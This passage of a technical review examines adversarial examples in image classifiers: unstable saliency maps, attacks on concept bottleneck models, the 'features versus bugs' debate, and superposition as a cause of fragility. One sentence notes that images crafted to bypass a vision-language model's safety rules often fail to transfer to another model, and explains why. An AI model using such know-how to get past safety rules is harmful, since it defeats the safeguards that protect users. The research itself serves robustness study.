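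*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests saliency maps with adversarial attacks because random samples cannot cover every direction around an image. On ImageNet, its version of Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on every network and measure, and on average it was about 90 times as stable as the next best method.

### Robust predictions and robust explanations

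A robust prediction can have an unstable saliency map. Suppose a one-pixel model's score near some image is f(x) = 5 + 0.001 sin(1000x), where a positive score means "dog". The score stays between 4.999 and 5.001, so no small perturbation changes the answer. Yet the gradient is cos(1000x), which can swing from 1 to −1 when x changes by 0.003, less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale. A stable map doesn't guarantee a robust prediction either, since a linear classifier's map is the same for every image, even one close to the decision boundary.

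Robust predictions give some protection. If the length of the gradient never exceeds K, two maps can differ by at most 2K, so small gradients keep the absolute change in a map small. But software usually rescales maps for display, which can make a small change look large. The attack of Zhang and colleagues has to change the prediction, so it fails on any image whose prediction no perturbation within the budget can change. Robust predictions don't rule out the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

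The experiments on adversarially trained networks suggest a partial link. Bhusal and colleagues found that these networks' saliency maps changed less under random noise, but they did not search for the perturbations that would change the maps most.

### Models built to be interpretable

Saliency maps explain a model after training, so the explanation can differ from how the model makes its predictions. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the explanation built in. One network predicts a vector c of values between 0 and 1, one for each nameable concept, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". A second model, often linear, predicts the class from these values alone. If it is linear, the class scores are Wc + b, and each concept contributes exactly its weight times its value. A user can also correct a wrong concept value and see the prediction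 change.

An ordinary deep network still maps the image to concepts, so in principle an attacker who changes the pixels can change the concepts. The false prediction then comes with a false explanation that supports it. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) studied attacks on the concept layer using photographs of 15 bird species with 312 labelled attributes. The model was a ResNet-18 followed by two linear layers, one for concepts and one for species.

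With a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest change that makes a wrong class t overtake the correct class y. The change points along the difference between the two classes' weights, and its length is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{\text{score of } y-\text{score of } t}{\|w_t-w_y\|_2}.$$

For the standard model, the average length of the change was 0.46, about the same as changing 21 of the 312 concepts by 0.1 each. As a defence, Sridhar added a training term that rewards a larger minimum change, and varied the term's strength.

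| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

Sridhar's abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but no single model achieved both. The model that reached 4,250 lost more than ten points of accuracy, and the one that stayed close to the baseline accuracy reached 14.30.

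The largest values also can't be real distances to a decision boundary. Two lists of 312 concept values between 0 and 1 are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a model correctly sorts 61.6% of images into 15 species, its predictions must change somewhere between the concept values of one species and those of another, so the boundary can't be thousands of units away. Even 14.30 looks too high, because two correctly classified images of different species can't both be more than about 8.8, half of that maximum, from the boundary between them. The values may be so large because Sridhar's full formula adds a fixed constant to the difference in scores. If training shrinks the weights, dividing this constant by them gives a huge number even if the model is no harder to fool.

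The formula changes the concept values directly, so it is also uncertain how far the results apply to an attacker who can change only the image. Larger concept changes need not require larger pixel changes, although Sridhar argues that they always do. Suppose that one concept equals the first pixel and another equals ten times the second pixel. Changing the first concept by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 0.1, while changing the second by 0.2 takes only 0.02. The direct evidence about pixels consists of two example images on which the standard model changed its answer and the defended model did not. The experiment also did not include an ordinary network for comparison, so it does not show that concept bottlenecks make a model easier to attack.

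One advantage of named concepts over a saliency map is that a person can check them against the picture. If the model predicts a straight beak and the photograph shows a curved one, something is wrong. This check works best when an attack changes a few concepts by a lot. If it changes 21 concepts by 0.1 each, the person may find no visible mismatch.

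## Features that models use and people cannot see

An ordinary network's gradient map may look like static because the network relies on patterns that look like static. The map would then be faithful, and no saliency method could make it readable without hiding some of those patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) takes this view and traces fragility and unreadability to the same patterns. The argument has three premises: images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, and people can't perceive these reversible patterns. If all three are true, an attacker can fool the model by reversing the patterns, and an explanation that mentions only what people see leaves out part of what the model uses.

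Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

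This definition doesn't mention people. But if the perturbation budget is too small to notice, an attacker can reverse such a feature while the picture looks the same, so nobody can tell the feature's value by looking. Under that condition, the third premise follows from the first.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues use a simple data model to show why accuracy and robustness can conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

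With d = 100 and η = 0.3, a single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean 0.3 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong side by that amount, which moves the mean to 0.3 on the wrong side and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

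Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this trade-off. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate on unchanged data is at most r, its robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,r,$$

which is 19r for p = 0.95. To see why, consider 1,000 examples and a classifier with 99% accuracy. The strong feature is wrong in about 50 examples, and the classifier makes at most 10 errors, so it must side with the weak features in at least 40 of the 50. The attacker now reverses the weak features in the 950 examples whose strong feature is right. These look just like the examples in which the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time. At best it gets 190 examples right, or 19%.

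Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers for MNIST. When they used only the pixels that correlated well with the label, ordinary training produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

The trade-off is unavoidable in the data model, but it may be avoidable for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues give another artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

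### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from adversarial examples:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For every training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict it, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "frog".
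4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image got a random class. In the shifted version, each class got the next one in the list, so every dog became a frog. They also repeated the experiment on part of ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes, with a budget of 3. These are the accuracies on unaltered test images:

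| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned a lot from labels that look wrong to people. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the nine classes are very uneven in size. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes, so if the test set has the same proportions, a model that always answered "dog" would score 58%.

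The shifted version is the better test because the visible features in its training images are all paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only those features would call an unaltered dog a frog. Ilyas and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of unaltered images. When they instead used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the network trained on the resulting images gave the shifted label for 65.5% and the correct label for 5.8%, which suggests that those perturbations contained few useful non-robust features.

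Non-robust features would also explain transferability, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

Another experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, an unrelated image was changed until the last hidden layer of a robust network responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% accuracy without attacks and 21.9% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Under the same attacks, ordinary training on the original images gave 0% and adversarial training gave 70.9%.

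### Leaked features and perturbations that teach nothing

One objection is that the new network copies the first one, whose predictions determined the perturbations. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on their experiment, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. The second network may be copying the first one's features, which would be consistent with their claim.

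*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raised a more specific problem. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If target labels are chosen at random, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs. After the attack their values are 1.1 and −0.9, which average 0.1, while the images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn from this small difference. Shifted targets prevent this, because every image labelled "cat" is then a dog with a value of −0.9, so a network that used the feature would learn the wrong answer.

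Goh measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a linear model whose robustness can be calculated exactly. The classifier trained on the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, which is the ImageNet figure. The network trained on random-target CIFAR-10 images reached 63.3%, so leakage is a larger part of the result than Goh's comparison suggests, and nonlinear features might reveal more of it. The classifier trained on the shifted images reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result.

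Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. The method attacks a network f while keeping ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀, trained for the same task, on the correct answer. With correct class y and target t, the attacker minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

Nakkiran then tested whether the examples fooled a newly trained network, and used them to repeat the shifted-target experiment. All the networks were ResNet18s for CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the altered images.

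| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations barely transferred, and networks trained on them learned the visible content of the images. The results for PGD also qualify the original experiment. Even when networks were trained on ordinary adversarial examples made with ℓ∞ attacks, they learned the visible content better than the invisible patterns, so networks do not always rely on non-robust features when these conflict with visible ones.

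Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a network fragile, using data with no non-robust features, at least in any sense that depends only on the data. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

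Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. We can take any robust feature and add a term that is zero on all real images but large on images very close to them. The new feature predicts the label equally well, but an attacker can easily reverse it, so by this definition every data set with a robust feature also has a non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such constructions, but argue that networks could not have learned to classify new images from them. They also accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain.

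### How many adversarial examples use features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial examples exploit features that other networks also use and how often they exploit bugs in one network. They first repeated the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and of Nakkiran, with similar results. Then they attacked a network and showed each successful adversarial example to four other networks that had the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. They scored each example by how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output. The score is 1 if the output changes about as much as it would if the image were replaced with one from the target class, and 0 if the output stays the same, which means the example exploits a bug in the attacked network.

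For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1 with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the standard 8/255. So bugs account for many of the smallest successful perturbations, while nearly all successful attacks at 8/255 change something that the other networks also use. The score doesn't show whether this shared pattern belongs to the images or is a flaw that the same training produces every time.

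The two kinds of weakness also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low when they change slightly. Crawford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and greatly reduced the share of bugs. But the average perturbation needed to manipulate features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. A network can thus become somewhat more robust while the features it uses remain just as fragile, and there is no reason to expect it to be easier to understand.

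They also re-examined the attempt to remove non-robust features from the training data. A network trained on the cleaned images had 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks again manipulated features, so the network had learned non-robust features through ordinary training on images meant to exclude them. Cleaning the data once is evidently not enough to control what a network learns.

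In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that non-robust features are useful in general. They built images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features of a classifier, and trained networks on them in several ways, some without labels. One method without labels, contrastive learning, trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image alike. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, this ratio was 0.65 for non-robust features with ordinary supervised training, but 0.07 with contrastive learning and 0.14 with a diffusion model. For robust features, it was between 0.78 and 0.88 with the same three methods.

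Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This limits what we can learn from them about images in general, but an explanation of an ordinary classifier's predictions still has to include any shortcuts the classifier uses.

Non-robust features also occur in medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) repeats the random-target experiment on five sets of small images. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may account for part of this accuracy.

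They also compared ordinary with adversarially trained networks, on unchanged images and on images with noise, blur and other corruptions:

| Images | Ordinary, unchanged | Adversarial, unchanged | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarial, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Giving up non-robust features therefore lowers accuracy only if new images resemble the training images. A hospital whose scanner produces noisier images might prefer the robust network even if it expects no attacks. However, Mouton and colleagues tested artificial corruptions, not images from another hospital.

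### Features from the neural tangent kernel

The relabelling experiments identify non-robust features only indirectly, through what a second network learns. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) calculates these features from a formula. The method relies on the fact that an extremely wide network, trained in very small steps, predicts by comparing a new image with all the training images. The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how similar two images are by how similarly changes in the weights affect the network's output on each. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends on the architecture and does not change during training.

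If X is the list of training images and Y the list of their labels, the similarities between all pairs of training images form a matrix with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The fully trained network's output is then a sum with one term per eigenvector:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i} \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,v_i^{\top}Y.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each term as a feature and measured how well it alone classified images before and after a one-step attack, using MNIST and the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which a network learns first, tended to be robust. People could also interpret some of them, such as one for the dominant colour and one for horizontal edges. But many of the first 100 features predicted the label well before the attack but failed under it, and they describe these features as looking random to people.

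These features depend on the data and the architecture, so they can't be accidents of one network's training. Perturbations calculated from the kernel also reduced the accuracy of real two-layer networks to 0%, but only when the networks were very wide and trained in small steps. Tsilivis and Kempe also tried to build a robust classifier from only the robust features, but could not make it perform well. Adversarial training seems to do more than discard features, because in a deeper network it changed the kernel and put more weight on the largest eigenvalues.

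### Invisible and inexplicable

Casper weighs seven lines of evidence on whether adversarial examples are features or bugs. Three are inconclusive because they fit either view: the link between robustness and interpretability, transferability, and the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. For example, adversarial training might lower accuracy simply because it restricts the model. Casper counts the relabelling experiment as strong evidence for features. The kernel results are weaker evidence because real networks might not use the features that the approximation finds. Casper counts the evidence on superposition as moderately in favour of features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) takes its title from a rival account, in which interference between features in the same layer explains the fragility.

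Casper takes Nakkiran's result to mean that neither view is entirely right, but notes that the attacker needed an extra loss term to produce bugs. Crawford and colleagues later found that ordinary PGD also produces many bugs at small perturbation budgets, which weakens this point. At the usual budgets, their results support Casper's overall conclusion that adversarial examples are mostly features.

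Casper concludes that useful features which people can't interpret are a problem for methods that depend on an intuitive understanding of networks, because people may never fully understand a non-robust network intuitively. He leaves open the possibility of a full explanation, but thinks it probably can't use features that people grasp intuitively. Ilyas and colleagues likewise argue that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models rely on non-robust features. They argue that methods that make explanations look cleaner hide some of what the model uses, so the training has to change.

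This is convincing if "meaningful" means recognisable in the picture, but a pattern can be invisible to the eye and still easy to explain. Suppose every photograph of a ship in a training set came from one camera, whose sensor leaves the same faint noise on each picture. A network could use the noise to recognise ships, and a tiny perturbation could erase it. Nobody would see the noise in a photograph, but an analyst could find it by averaging many of the pictures and describe it in one sentence. The classifier that averages 100 weak features is just as easy to explain, although it has almost no robust accuracy. In the kernel model, every feature that looks random has an exact formula. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* that commentators on their experiments visualised useful non-robust features.

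In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used experiments to describe cues in photographs that people don't see. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. Only the ordinary network classified 5,002 of the pictures correctly, and only the robust one classified another 2,140 correctly. They attribute the second group to non-robust cues that mislead the ordinary network. When they removed fine detail from these pictures with a frequency filter, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. When they transplanted the fine detail into other pictures, the network gave those pictures the original wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail apparently misleads the network only in combination with the rest of the picture.

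These results are less precise than they may seem. Any two networks disagree on some pictures, and if a group contains only pictures that a network got wrong, the network's accuracy on that group cannot fall when the pictures change. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 pictures out of the group and 873 others into it. Still, Zhang and colleagues learned that the cues involve fine detail and depend on its position, without recognising them by eye.

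The number of features may be a greater obstacle to explaining a network than people's inability to see them. The averaging classifier can be explained briefly because its 100 weak features all work the same way. If a network combines thousands of unrelated patterns, each with a small effect, an exact explanation could be too long for anyone to follow. None of these experiments measured how many non-robust features a network uses or how briefly they could be described.

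## Whether superposition makes models both fragile and hard to read

A layer of an image network often has only a few hundred units, but the network may need to represent many more features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving features overlapping directions. This overlap would make a network hard to read, because a single unit would respond to several unrelated features. It could also make the network fragile, because an attacker could use some features to disturb others that overlap with them. If both effects are real, superposition is a shared cause of fragility and unreadability.

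### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose that the activations of a layer form a vector h, which is a sum of feature directions v_i of length 1, each multiplied by the activation a_i of its feature. To read feature j, a later layer takes the inner product of h with v_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, split the result into two parts:

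$$v_j^\top h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first part is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features. If all directions are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero. But a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions, so some must overlap when there are more features than dimensions.

Overlap does little harm on ordinary images if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most images. Only a few terms of the sum are then nonzero, and a ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias can remove the remaining interference.

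An attacker can defeat this filter. Suppose the direction for "dog" has an inner product of 0.1 with the directions of 200 other features. On a picture without a dog, five of these features are active with a value of 1, so the interference is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a bias of −0.5 cancels it. The attacker raises all 200 features by 0.05 each. Together, these small changes add 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the dog readout, as much as a real dog would. A real attacker changes pixels, so the example assumes that a small change to the image can raise many features slightly at once.

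Superposition also makes units respond to unrelated features, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a rotation can do the same. If a layer has two units and two features whose directions are at right angles to each other, but each direction is at 45 degrees to both units, then each unit responds to both features. The units are hard to interpret even though the features do not interfere with each other.

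### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn superposition by themselves. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

When the network had two dimensions for five features that were rarely zero, it represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

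The matrix WᵀW shows how each input affects each output. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use each of the extra entries. Elhage and colleagues tested this with ℓ2 attacks whose length was 10% of the average input's. Attacks by gradient descent often failed because most ReLU units were switched off, a case of gradient masking, so they calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

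A short calculation suggests why. If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, the most that an ℓ2 attack of a given length can change a feature's readout is proportional to the length of that feature's row in WᵀW. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared row lengths average at least n/m, however the vectors are arranged. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the largest squared error an attacker can cause in one feature is therefore on average at least five times what it would be without overlap.

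Superposition would also explain why robust models are less accurate, since they would have to represent fewer features, and why they are easier to interpret, since the remaining features would overlap less. It would explain why attacks transfer between networks, if different networks arrange their features alike. However, Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition matters in practice. They briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but to remove it completely they needed attacks with a norm 80% of the input's.

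### Casper's objections and the replies

Casper pointed out in 2023 that this experiment shows only a correlation. A network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to manipulate, so the number of features, rather than their overlap, may explain the fragility.

Casper also doubted the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant can raise this measure without changing which class the network predicts. A commenter replied that the toy model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction. Casper accepted this, and the commenter agreed that the measure does not carry over to other networks. Casper's concern about initial weights, which programmers usually scale to the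 width of the layer, matters only when an experiment varies the width.

Casper gave the most weight to an objection about the shape of networks. If narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with the same size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. Another commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if both kinds learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that a narrow layer has to hold more information per neuron than a wide one to carry the same information about the image.

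Both arguments depend on how many features each layer represents. A deep network can discard features from one layer to the next, so its narrow layers are not necessarily more crowded. Depth also changes many other things about a network, so comparing network shapes provides weak evidence either way.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in toy models that compress 100 equally important features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, which changes how much superposition the models learn, and attacked each one with a single gradient step after adding a little noise to avoid gradient masking. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable. When they used the attack of Elhage and colleagues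 instead, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the models arranged their features in antipodal pairs, probably because raising one feature of a pair pushes the readout of the other below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

This experiment doesn't fully answer Casper. Every model had the same width, so the starting weights are not a concern, but models with more superposition still represented more features. The sparsity of the test data also changed with that of the training data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, because sparse inputs leave fewer ReLU units open to an attacker.

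In the reverse experiment, they trained the same kind of model on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial examples. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary model had twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training apparently does more than reduce the number of features.

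In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features disappear, using the same toy model with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones whose values were 30 times as large. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, whereas the ordinary models kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi treats the weak features as a stand-in for non-robust features and concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding them.

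The size of the attack budget makes the result less surprising. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so the budget of 10% of the average input length is close to 1. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can erase one or create a false one without using the whole budget. Elimadi also chose levels of sparsity at which adversarial training was known to remove more features. The experiment demonstrates a possible mechanism, but we can't infer from it how often the mechanism operates in networks trained on photographs.

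### Predicting an attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues studied a task in which the features and the correct answer are known even after an attack. The input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix W_e, then scores each class c by taking the inner product of a vector w_c with the compressed input.

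Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of class t above that of class s. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores by (w_t − w_s)ᵀW_eδ. For a fixed ℓ2 length, this change is largest when

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The trained networks encoded the evidence for a class in the compressed layer along nearly the same direction they used to compute its score. The attack therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), which depends on how the class directions overlap.

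One of their examples has three classes in two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If w₃ points halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If w₃ is (1, −1)/√2 instead, the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The attack then changes the evidence for class 3 most, although class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. This would seem arbitrary to someone who looks only at the input.

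The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the formula predicts. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition because PGD follows the gradient. In a linear network, the gradient of a score difference is exactly what the formula gives, whether or not the class directions overlap.

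The better evidence comes from experiments that changed the overlap. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to all others, attacks between the other classes left its evidence alone. They also varied the number of classes per dimension separately from the width of the layer, and measured accuracy under attack:

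| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The results in this table counter Casper's objection about confounding, at least for this task. A network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%. Crowding more features into each dimension did more harm here than having more features overall. The errors in networks with one class per dimension may not be adversarial examples, because a perturbation can also change which class actually has the most evidence.

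### Why attacks transfer

In this model, adversarial examples transfer between two networks if their features have the same arrangement up to a rotation. Rotating all the directions in a network's compressed layer doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change the best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which features occur together in the training data. Features that are often active together interfere most, so training tends to keep them apart. Strong correlations therefore leave fewer possible arrangements. The researchers trained networks from different random starting weights and compared 45 pairs of networks under each condition. The middle column gives the correlation between two networks' feature overlaps when 6 classes are represented in 2 dimensions.

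| Training data | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.18 | 5% |
| Features correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All features correlated in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The best attack depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, which is the whole function from input to scores. Two linear networks that compute the same function therefore share their best attacks, even if their hidden layers are not rotations of each other. Superposition adds an account of why the function contains unwanted connections between classes and why the data can make these connections the same in different networks. This is compatible with the view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, since that view concerns which patterns networks learn and superposition concerns how they store them.

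Attacks can also transfer between models without a shared arrangement. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the input from attacks on a model's internal representation. Attacks on the input usually transferred, but attacks on the representation transferred only under additional conditions, such as closely aligned geometries. The paper uses this difference to explain why images that bypass one vision-language model's safety rules often fail on another. The component that connects the image to the language model represents images differently in each model, so an attack through the image behaves like an attack on the representation.

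### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To see whether the geometry matters for photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For every successful attack, they used input gradients to estimate the perturbation's effect on each class score. They then calculated the correlation, across classes, between these estimates and w_c · (w_t − w_s), the effect that the overlaps predict. They left out the original class and the target, which would have inflated the correlation.

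In one example, an attack made the network mistake a truck for a car. The perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
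| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell with wider layers on three other data sets and in two other architectures. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. A network without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern when stronger weight decay made it use fewer dimensions. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6.

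The design itself produces part of this correlation. Each score is an inner product with the vector in the narrow layer, so an attack that moves this vector from the original class towards the target must also change the other scores according to their overlaps. The vector has few other ways to move in two dimensions.

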